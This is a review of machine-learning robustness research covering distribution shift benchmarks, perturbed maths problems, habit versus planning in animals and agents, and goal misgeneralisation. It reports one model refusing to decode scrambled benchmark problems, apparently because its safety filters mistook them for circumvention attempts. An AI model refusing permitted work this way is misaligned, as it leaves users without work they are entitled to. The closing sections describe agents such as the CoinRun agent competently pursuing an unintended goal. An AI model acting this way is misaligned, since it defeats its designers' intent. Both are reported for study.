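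A hospital would find it difficult to act on this, because the algorithm chose the X-rays based on how models had done on them, and the medical records only partly describe the chosen ones. A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of them, only slightly more than the 61% in the full test set. The result does show that picking the model with the best average can give some patients worse results, and that this won't show in a benchmark's overall score.

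Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that training label errors combined with irrelevant features can also disrupt the linear relation between accuracy on the original and shifted data. In one experiment, they trained models on handwritten digits whose colour usually went with the digit, then tested them on data with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and digit. The relation broke down for models trained until they reproduced every wrong label, but it held when the training labels were correct or training stopped early. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that with spurious correlations the points form a crescent instead of a line.

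### Special training methods

Many researchers have designed training methods to withstand a shift. These methods typically use data from several settings, such as four hospitals, and are meant to find patterns that hold in all of them, which researchers hope will also hold in a fifth. Ordinary training pools the data and minimises the average error.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions, using a testbed called DomainBed. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialized methods on every dataset. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model, which made their reported gains hard to compare.

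A method's accuracy in the fifth hospital can vary quite a lot with its settings. A researcher who picks the settings that do best there has used labels from a hospital that is supposed to be new to the model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among its versions, and they compared three such rules. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points to another possible leak that DomainBed's protocol allows. Models usually start from a network trained on another large dataset, which may already contain images like those in the test.

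The result may mean that the special methods don't work. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, arguing that many popular benchmarks don't include the harmful changes in spurious correlations that the methods should protect against. A method gains nothing by discarding a pattern from training that still helps in the test. On this view, a benchmark on which accuracy follows the line is a poor test of such methods. This explanation is plausible but would be more convincing if the special methods clearly beat ordinary training on benchmarks where the relation reverses. For now, a team with data from several hospitals has little reason to expect much from a special method unless the team has identified a particular misleading pattern.

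### CLIP and the question of what it had already seen

Changing the training data has had a much larger effect on robustness than changing the training method. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from a huge number of captioned web images. It can classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes, without training on the task. Models trained on ImageNet do poorly on sketches and paintings of familiar objects, but CLIP does well on them and lies far above the line.

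An early explanation for CLIP's robustness was that it learned from captions instead of fixed labels. Alex Fang and colleagues tested this in 2022 and found that the choice of training images mattered much more than the captions, the training objective or the size of the dataset. The images might have helped because a diverse collection of photographs teaches a model to recognise objects in any style, or because they included many sketches and paintings. Removing near-copies of the test images from the training data had not reduced CLIP's performance much, but this left millions of other drawings in place.

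Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated the two possibilities. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, as renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or as ambiguous, and trained classifiers on most of them. They then used the classifiers to sort about 200 million images, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the images in each category should belong there. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Finally, they trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of equal size, with and without renditions, and removed images of the wrong kind from the tests.

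| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while its accuracy on natural images hardly changed. Most of CLIP's apparent ability to handle a new style therefore came from having trained on that style. Training on natural images still helped somewhat, since the more of them a model had seen, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

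The result is different for shifts between kinds of photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture, so the gain cannot come from sketches. It could still come from web photographs taken at odd angles or in unusual places, like those in ObjectNet, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not filter those out.

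These models are small by current standards, and their accuracy is low. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales because the relative loss stayed about the same as the dataset grew from 4 million to 57 million images. The extrapolation is reasonable, but the largest web datasets are many times bigger.

### The line in language and vision-language models

Effective robustness is even harder to measure for a language model trained on much of the web than for CLIP, because there may be no text that is clearly new to the model. The measurement requires a baseline fitted to models that haven't trained on the shifted data, and nobody can easily produce one for web-scale language models.

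One alternative is to compare a model's loss on one body of text with its loss on another. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that these losses also follow regular trends, and that the training data determines which trend a model follows. Model size, the way the model splits text into tokens and even a switch between very different architectures usually had limited effect. This agrees with the image results, where more training of the same kind moved models along a line but training on different data could move them off it.

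The evidence for vision-language models is harder to interpret. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested these models, without any extra training, on the image sets where the relation had reversed. The relation was positive again, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against concluding that these models resist spurious correlations. The models hadn't trained specifically on the "ordinary" images, so both tests may have been equally unfamiliar to them, or equally familiar if the public datasets were in their training data.

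A positive correlation also doesn't mean the losses are small. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 86.7% of ordinary items correctly, and 74.9% and 58.9% of the items in two shifted sets. The paper's other scores imply that half the items in the ordinary and harder sets had a positive answer, so guessing would get 50%. Newer models may well do better, but broad training did not make GPT-4o immune to a shift.

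As of 2026, the linear relation seems reliable for comparing the average accuracy of models with similar training data on many ordinary shifts. It is much less reliable for particular groups of cases, for shifts where a misleading pattern in the training data no longer holds, or for models whose training data differ or are unknown.

### Real users' prompts

Most of these benchmarks use tasks with a single correct answer, but people make many kinds of requests to language models, and those requests change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework they call LENS. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to the models in return for sharing their data. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first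 prompt and answer from each of 479,000 English conversations.

They divided the prompts in three ways:

- By time, into 12 equal periods. A model trained on earlier periods had to answer prompts from a later one, which gave 64 settings.
- By user group, based on when a person first appeared in the data and how many prompts a day they sent. Eight groups had enough data, which gave 56 settings.
- By place, using nine cities, states or regions such as Tokyo, Paris and California, which gave 72 settings.

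These 192 settings used 27 different training sets, each made up of prompts and OpenAI's answers to them. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each set, producing 81 fine-tuned models. Each setting compared a model trained on prompts from the target period, group or place with one trained on other prompts. Both answered the same 100 target prompts, which neither had trained on, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie.

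The abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)", meaning that the model trained on other prompts lost 73% of these head-to-head comparisons, not that its accuracy fell by 73%. If the rival's answers were slightly better every time, the loss rate would be 100%, even though users might barely notice the difference. The 73% figure also combines very different results. MAUVE, in the table, measures how similar two collections of text are, and it averaged 0.96 for random samples of WildChat prompts.

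| What changed | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The effect of time was modest. Excluding ties, the model trained on older data lost about 54% of comparisons, though it tended to lose more as its data got older. This may understate the effect of old data, because the other model's training set also included prompts from the earlier periods.

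The results for user groups are much more surprising. Measured by MAUVE, prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the losses were twice as high. A win rate of 2% is very low when the two models are copies of the same base model and differ only in a small amount of fine-tuning. A general bias in the judge probably doesn't explain this, since the same judge rated the models almost equal in the time settings.

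Repeated templates could explain some of the losses. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent the same instructions with a new message inserted. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but such near-copies could still appear in both the rival model's training data and the test data. The rival model would then be better suited to particular users' habits, which is useful in practice but different from suiting a whole group. Templates can't explain all of the losses, which were high for nearly all pairs of groups.

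Seegmiller and Preum measured how similar random samples of prompts were, but they didn't report head-to-head comparisons of models fine-tuned on different random samples. That control would help a great deal in explaining the lopsided results. If such models each won about half the time, the lopsided results would have to come from the difference between groups or places. If one of them lost 80% of the time, most of the effect would have some other cause.

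Even if the figures hold up, they apply to fairly small models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 prompts from a single group, place or stretch of time. This resembles the situation of a company that adapts a model to its first customers and then expands abroad, but not that of a general assistant trained on prompts from all over the world. The study doesn't test how much broader training data would have helped.

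## Experiments that alter familiar problems without changing how they are solved

Instead of relying on a natural shift, with its several changes at once, an experimenter can take a problem that a model already solves, make one known change to it, and ask again. If the method of solution stays the same, a model that has learned the method should do about as well as before. (Changes that make the old method wrong, like the harder ones in MATH-Perturb, test something else.)

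Many of these experiments start from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The original problem in the table and the version with new numbers follow an example in Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. The other rows are invented.

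| Change | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many does she sell in all? | 72 |
| Name | Ingrid sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many does she sell in all? | 72 |
| Numbers | Natalia sells 30 clips in April and a fifth as many in May. How many does she sell in all? | 36 |
| Wording | Natalia's sales in May were half of the 48 clips she sold in April. What was her total? | 72 |
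| Irrelevant clause | Natalia sells 48 clips in April, when it rains on 5 days, and half as many in May. How many does she sell in all? | 72 |
| Layout | ailataN slles 84 spilc ni lirpA dna flah sa ynam ni .yaM woH ynam seod ehs lles ni ?lla | 72 |

Because each altered problem is paired with its original, the experimenter can count the pairs that "break" (right before the change, wrong after) and the pairs that the change "fixes" (wrong before, right after). The drop in accuracy is the number of broken pairs minus the number of fixed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Pairing keeps differences in difficulty between problems from hiding a small effect, but it doesn't remove random variation in the model's answers. Some pairs might break even if the second question were identical to the first. Repeating the originals shows how often this happens.

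### Names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers and filled each template in 50 ways. This gave them 50 test sets, each with one version of every problem. They kept the numbers close to the original range so that the arithmetic wouldn't get much harder. They tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

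Accuracy was generally lower on the altered problems, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered it more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the altered sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data.

They also emphasise how much each model's score varied from one altered set to another. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, and they argue that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary like this. But the scores of any model that makes occasional mistakes will vary. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, whatever the names and numbers. Its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard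 deviation of 4 points, and its best score across 50 sets will typically be about 18 points above its worst. A 12-point spread is therefore weak evidence that particular numbers mattered, and the lower average is better evidence.

Barker and colleagues automated the alterations and tested newer models on more problems. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, writes a formula for each problem (for Natalia, April sales plus April sales divided by 2) and proposes new values. Software checks that the formula reproduces the original answer and then calculates the new one. The text is harder to get right than the formula. If the 2 changes to a 5, "half as many" has to become "a fifth as many", and if the problem mentions a quantity twice, both mentions have to change. After strict automatic checks, only 732 of 1,885 GSM8K problems remained, compared with more than 90% of the shorter problems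 in two other collections, MAWPS and MultiArith.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, new numbers | MultiArith, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

Barker and colleagues report drops on GSM8K of 12 points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma4. The last two figures are too high. Barker and colleagues measure every drop from 100% because GPT-OSS had correctly answered all the questions they altered, but the other two models had got some of those questions wrong. The first column of the table, which covers 2,000 questions, allows a rough correction. If the 732 problems were typical of the ones GPT-OSS solved, DeepSeek-R1 would have got between 82% and 88% of the originals right, so its real drop would be about 1 to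 7 points, and Gemma4's would be about 6 to 12.

The figure for GPT-OSS may also be too high, because selecting the questions it got right includes those it got right by luck. If its errors were entirely random, it would score about 94% on a second attempt at the same originals, which would account for nearly half of the 12 points. Its errors are probably not that random, so some real sensitivity to new numbers seems likely on GSM8K, though much less than the headline figures suggest. There is little sign of this sensitivity on the shorter problems.

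A single question can show a much bigger effect. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. They ran four versions of the question 60 times each with GPT-4, under several styles of prompt. GPT-4 was almost never right when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister. Errors at a constant rate could not produce such a difference.

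Nezhurina and colleagues also asked easier questions about the same kind of family, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question and needs the same addition. Models did well on these controls, so they could evidently read the sentences, do the sums and recognise Alice as a girl. They were unreliable at combining those steps from the brother's point of view. However, the four versions differ in order as well as in their numbers, since two mention the brothers first and two the sisters. Repeating a question 60 times shows how well a model answers that question, but not how often such questions come up in ordinary use.

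The later journal version, Nezhurina et al. (2026), *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did clearly better than conventional language models, but their performance still varied strongly between versions of the same problem. Both models were at least a year old by then, so the result may not hold for current models.

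### Running the calculation as a program

If models know the method but make mistakes when they apply it to new numbers, letting a computer do the arithmetic should make them more robust. Kutakh (2026) tested this in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered GSM-Symbolic problems. The model either reasoned in writing, wrote one program for the whole problem, or wrote and ran a short program for each step, seeing each result before continuing.

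| Method | Original | Altered | Broken pairs | Fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| A program for each step | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Code didn't help. Written reasoning broke least often, but the difference between the methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). The test also treated the three sets of results as independent, even though they came from the same problems.

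Much of the difference may come from one template. In Problem 91, a man who has 40 cannoli buys 60 more, along with "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he bought or than the 100 he now has. The code methods failed on 9 of the problem's 11 altered versions and written reasoning failed on 2, although all the methods had done almost perfectly on the original. This template could therefore account for 7 of the 13 extra broken pairs for the single-program method. Kutakh suggests that code commits a model to one reading of a problem, whereas written reasoning leaves room to reconsider. That is plausible, but one badly worded question is weak evidence for it.

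Another template shows how an error in the answer key can look like an error in the model. Pat has a 111-foot flower bed, her flowers are 12 inches wide, and she leaves 1.5 feet between plants. She already has 17 flowers and pays $6 for each additional one. All three methods gave about $162 every time, but the answer key gives $342. That figure seems to come from dividing 111 by 1.5, which leaves no room for the flowers. Allowing 2.5 feet per plant gives 44 plants and a cost of $162. Kutakh treats this as a misunderstanding by the model, but recommends that researchers check such items with people. Because the model was marked wrong on every version, the item lowers both accuracies without affecting the drop.

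There was also little room for code to help, since Haiku 4.5 got almost 98% of the originals right without it. The altered problems had been public before its training data ended, so it may have seen some of them too. Code helped more on harder calculations. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that running code beat written reasoning by 31.6 points on 40 algorithmic tasks. When a model wrote the code and then worked out the result itself, the advantage fell to 0.15 points. This suggests that the benefit comes from reliable execution, which matters less when the arithmetic is easy and the difficulty is in understanding the question.

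### Irrelevant clauses

The best-known result from GSM-Symbolic comes from a different alteration, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the correct answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

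Accuracy fell for every model the researchers tested. GPT-4o went from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the drop for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, exceeded 65%. The researchers then put eight worked versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, into the prompt. This didn't help most of the models they report results for. They concluded that models convert phrases into operations by matching them to patterns from training, so they subtract when they see "smaller".

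Another explanation is that people seldom mention a number in a short arithmetic problem unless it matters, so a solver may reasonably look for a way to use it. Whether that is a mistake depends on the clause, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release this part of their data.

For an independent re-run in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 therefore wrote a new clause, meant to be irrelevant, for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 were usable. Adding these clauses lowered accuracy by almost as much as in the original study. Two language models then audited the clauses, and the main analysis kept only the 117 that GPT-5.5 classed as truly irrelevant. For example, a remark that some boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls passed the audit, but a remark that last season's bags had held 8 kg each failed because a reader might take that as the weight to use.

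On the 117 remaining items, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o were each 0 to 2 points less accurate with the clause than without it, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. The experimenters used a version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study appeared, so its failures seem to depend much more on which clauses it got than on any later progress in models.

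The re-run also has serious limits. It has not been peer reviewed, and its model-written clauses may differ from the originals. With 117 items and accuracy of around 95%, the margin of error is roughly 4 points either way, so the result rules out a 30-point drop but not a small one. The two auditors often disagreed about which clauses to keep. One kept 12% and the other 36%, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement matters less because the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection.

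The auditors were themselves language models, which is a harder problem. If a clause misleads language models into using it, an auditor may call it ambiguous for the same reason, and the filter will then remove the items on which models fail. Human auditors would avoid this. The kiwi problem seems clear enough that most people would count the small fruit, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain every failure in the original study. But without the original items, nobody outside the team can find out how many were equally clear. The large drops from 2024 are therefore no longer good evidence that models cannot ignore irrelevant facts.

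### Text that the model has to decode

An experimenter can avoid ambiguity by changing only how a problem appears on the page. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, did this to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult competition for American secondary-school students. They used 13 transformations that a short program can reverse exactly:

- Three alter words, for instance by putting "not not" before them or by replacing them with opposites that the prompt defines.
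- Three mix in a second problem, alternating lines, words or single characters.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the letters in each word.
- Four arrange the characters in a grid, for instance in a "snake" that runs left to right along one row and right to left along the next.

For nearly all of these, the prompt explains the rule and tells the model to recover the problem before solving it.

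Of the three proprietary models, GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassify such text as an attempt to get around its restrictions. The five open-weight models lost up to 54% on average, and some scored zero on particular transformations. Changes to words did little harm. The worst results came from grids and from mixing characters, which break words into fragments that are rare in ordinary text.

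Even the direction in which the text snaked affected scores. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows and 65% when it snaked up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, fell from 16% to about 1%.

The mathematics is the same in every version, but decoding is an additional task, and a model can fail at it without being worse at mathematics. If a model recovers 60% of the problems correctly and solves 90% of those, it will score 54%, even if it would have solved 90% of the plain versions. Decoding also uses tokens, and Golikov and colleagues stopped each answer at about 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems.

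Golikov and colleagues ran a second experiment in plain text, to remove the decoding. They put several unrelated AIME problems into one prompt, asked the model to solve them all, and scored only the last. All five open-weight models did worse on that problem than when it appeared alone, while the proprietary models were less affected. Golikov and colleagues think the model's reasoning about the earlier problems interferes with its work on the last one. In the smaller open-weight models they examined, the earlier, irrelevant problems received between 10% and 16.5% of the attention (the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one) in the middle and later layers.

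This is good evidence that a long stretch of unrelated work can hurt a model's performance on a familiar kind of problem. The attention figures are weaker evidence for the mechanism, since some of that attention may be harmless. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original drop came from faulty decoding. One could measure that by scoring the decoded text itself, or by passing it to a copy of the model that hadn't done the decoding.

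### Rewriting that helps

A change of wording can also raise accuracy. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,064 mathematics, logic and programming problems without seeing the answers. One kind of rewrite lists a problem's subgoals, another turns the problem into a different kind of task (such as checking instead of calculating), and the third removes incidental detail. The researchers used automatic checks and human spot checks to look for rewrites that had changed the task.

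Eight models solved 56.0% of the original problems on average. If a problem counts as solved whenever the original or any rewrite led to a right answer, the figure is 83.6%. No user could achieve this, because picking the successful version requires knowing the answer. More versions also mean more chances to be right by luck. Zhang and colleagues checked how much this mattered using GPT-4o-mini:

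| What the model tried | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Original, one attempt | 43.7% |
| Original, six attempts | 54.8% |
| Original and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| Original and the structured rewrites | 76.0% |

Extra attempts and ordinary rewording explain some of the gain, but the structured rewrites add much more. That additional gain isn't purely an effect of form, because a list of subgoals gives the model a hint about how to approach the problem, even if it adds no new facts.

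Some gains may also come from clarifying the question. One programming task asked for a function to add a tuple to a list. GPT-4o-mini changed the existing list and failed the test, which expected a new list. A rewrite that asked what the list should look like afterwards led the model to return a new list. The model could apparently do both, but the original wording didn't specify which.

Rewriting a problem as a different kind of task lowered accuracy by about 25 points on search problems, where the solver has to find items that meet some condition, but it helped with optimisation and design. Zhang and colleagues turned these patterns into a rule for deciding when to rewrite and tested it on another 1,064 problems from the same benchmarks. Using the rule led to 199 rewrites and raised accuracy on those problems by 11.0 points. When a language model chose rewrites without the rule, accuracy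 fell by 5.6 points on the 208 problems it picked.

The two methods picked different problems, so the results for the full set make a fairer comparison. Average accuracy was 61.7% with the original wording, 63.8% with the rule and 60.0% without it. The practical gain over the original wording is therefore about 2 points, much less than the 28 points that seemed possible in hindsight.

### What a drop can mean

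Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret lower scores on altered problems as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. The lower scores could have several other causes, most of which researchers can check.

A model that has memorised the original answers will do worse on every altered version, even one that changes only a name. It will do just as badly on new problems of the same difficulty. In that case, the score drops because memorisation inflated the original score, not because the alteration made the model worse at solving the problems. The altered score is a better guide to how well the model will work for users.

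An ambiguous item tends to produce the same "wrong" answer repeatedly, often one that a sensible person might give. The obvious check is to have people solve the items without seeing the answer key, then drop any they disagree on. Few of these experiments do this, perhaps because it costs far more than using another model.

Refusals are easy to count separately from wrong answers, and worth separating because a refusal is less likely to mislead someone than a confident wrong answer. The remedy for refusals also probably lies in the model's safety training, not in its mathematics. An experimenter can check whether the extra load of an added step caused a failure by testing that step alone or by giving the model more room to write.

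If accuracy still drops after all these checks, the model is probably sensitive to the form of the problem. The questions about Alice come closest to showing this, because the controls rule out simpler failures and the swings in accuracy are too large to be chance. Even there, it is unclear what went wrong inside the model. It may have produced a practised answer, or started a real calculation and lost track of Alice halfway through. Because the old method still works in these experiments, habit and deliberation lead to the same correct answer, which makes them hard to tell apart.

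## Experiments on learned habits in game-playing agents and robots

To tell habit from deliberation, an experimenter needs a change that makes the practised action wrong. A standard test in psychology is outcome devaluation, in which researchers train an animal to perform an action for a reward, make the reward worthless to the animal, and see whether it keeps performing the action.

### Outcome devaluation

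In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. They next used a drug that causes nausea to make some rats dislike the food from the lever and the others dislike the second food. They then let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

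Withholding the food matters because a rat that pressed and got something disgusting could learn from that not to press. Rats also press less when nothing comes out, but this affects both groups. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from what the rats already knew about the food.

The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less, so their pressing was not purely habitual. Habits appeared in later experiments with much more training. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews studies in which moderately trained rats pressed less after the food was devalued, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. Even extensive training did not produce a habit when the rats had two actions that each earned a different food.

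The evidence that practice creates habits is weaker in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which longer training failed to make people more habitual. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026), 107 students trained for either one or three days to press keys for money, and then one of the outcomes was changed to cost them money. The extra training did not affect how much they persisted. Persistence was more common among people who had misunderstood the instructions about the change. Persistence is therefore good evidence of habit only if the subject has noticed the change, and this is also worth checking when the subject is a machine.

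### Stored values and planning

Daw and colleagues explain these results with ideas from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. One kind of learner stores a single number for each action in each situation, its estimate of the reward that will eventually follow. It chooses actions by comparing these numbers, which don't record what the reward is or how the action leads to it. The other kind has a model of the world that predicts the result of each action, and it plans by chaining these predictions.

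Suppose that going left pays 10 and going right pays 4, and that an agent has learned both values exactly. The payment for going left then drops to 0. A planner that someone tells about the change puts 0 into its model, compares it with 4 and goes right on the next try. The learner with stored values cannot use the news in this way. It has to go left, receive nothing and adjust its number:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

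With a learning rate of 0.1 and no reward, each try of left reduces its stored value by a tenth, leaving 10 × 0.9ⁿ after n tries. After eight tries the value is 4.30, so the learner still chooses left. After the ninth it is 3.87 and the learner switches, having missed nine rewards of 4. If the reward for right had been only 1, switching would have taken 22 tries. A learning rate of 0.5 would cut the nine tries to two, but it would also make the stored values fluctuate more whenever rewards varied by chance.

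Stored values avoid some problems with planning, which takes time and memory and can build up errors over a long chain of predictions. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. In their simulations, planning gave more certain estimates early on because it made better use of limited experience. After long training, stored values controlled lever pressing, but planning still controlled the last step before the food. This matches the general pattern in animals, though the result depends on their assumption that each step of planning adds some noise.

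An agent can also pass a devaluation test without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes learners that store which situations tend to follow an action, separately from how rewarding those situations are. When a reward changes, such a learner can update its preferences without searching through possible futures. It has more trouble when its actions start leading to different situations.

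### Planning with an outdated model

The planner in the example switched at once because someone corrected its model. Without that correction, the model would still have predicted 10 for going left, and the planner would have gone left too. A driverless car that plans its route on an old map has the same problem.

Researchers have tested planning programs by changing one part of an environment after training. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, this way on a simple task in which a car has to get up a hill. MuZero adapted much better than a method based on stored values, but still fell well short of an ideal planner. Two other programs that learn models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022).

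Such programs can have difficulty updating their models because they typically train on a store of past experience, and after a change most of the relevant entries are out of date. If a program discards the store and trains only on new experience, its network tends to forget the rest of the environment. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) got PlaNet and DreamerV2 to adapt effectively to changed rewards by deleting only the old entries close to the new ones. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, got agents to adapt effectively by using separate models for different parts of the environment. The early failures therefore seem to come more from how the programs maintained their models than from planning itself.

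### CoinRun

An experimenter can move a reward instead of devaluing it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any.

Researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 automatically generated game levels. The levels varied enough that the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves, but the coin it was meant to collect was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In testing, they put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

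The agent's score doesn't fully show this, because the agent often hits the coin on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often this would happen by accident, got it in 55.5%. Without the baseline, a reader might conclude that the standard agent had partly learned to look for coins.

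During training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, so the rewards did not favor learning to get the coin. This is a case of underspecification, as with the 50 image classifiers that diverged on pixelated photographs. But the CoinRun result was more systematic because it was consistent across random seeds, which suggests that going right was the easier rule to learn.

More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could cope with coins anywhere. Some tasks need more variety. In a maze game with cheese as the reward, the agent kept using the upper right corner as a guide until the cheese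 had appeared over quite a large region during training.

### Lost competence and the wrong goal

In CoinRun, an agent that falls into a pit and one that skilfully runs past the coin both score zero. Langosco and colleagues call the first a failure of capability and the second goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains competent in the new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They argue that goal misgeneralisation can be more dangerous, since a competent agent can do more damage than one that gets stuck. The CoinRun agent only missed a coin, but a delivery robot that efficiently took parcels to last week's address would probably cause more trouble than one that didn't move.

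They also give a formal way to separate the two. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent were pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals, with the path's probability under simple rules that map what the agent sees to a move. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that paths leading efficiently to the goal's old position were goal-directed, and about 7% for paths that mostly wandered. Because the researchers generated these paths by rule, the test supports the definition but provides little evidence about trained agents. The calculation also needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

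An agent can behave as if it had a goal without planning. A planner that looked for the fastest route to the right-hand end would also run past the coin. In another CoinRun test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent's network also produced an estimate of future reward, which had been used in training and was highest just before the wall. An agent that chose its moves by checking this estimate would have stayed there or come back, but this one ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Its moves came from a learned response to the picture, which is closer to a habit than to a plan.

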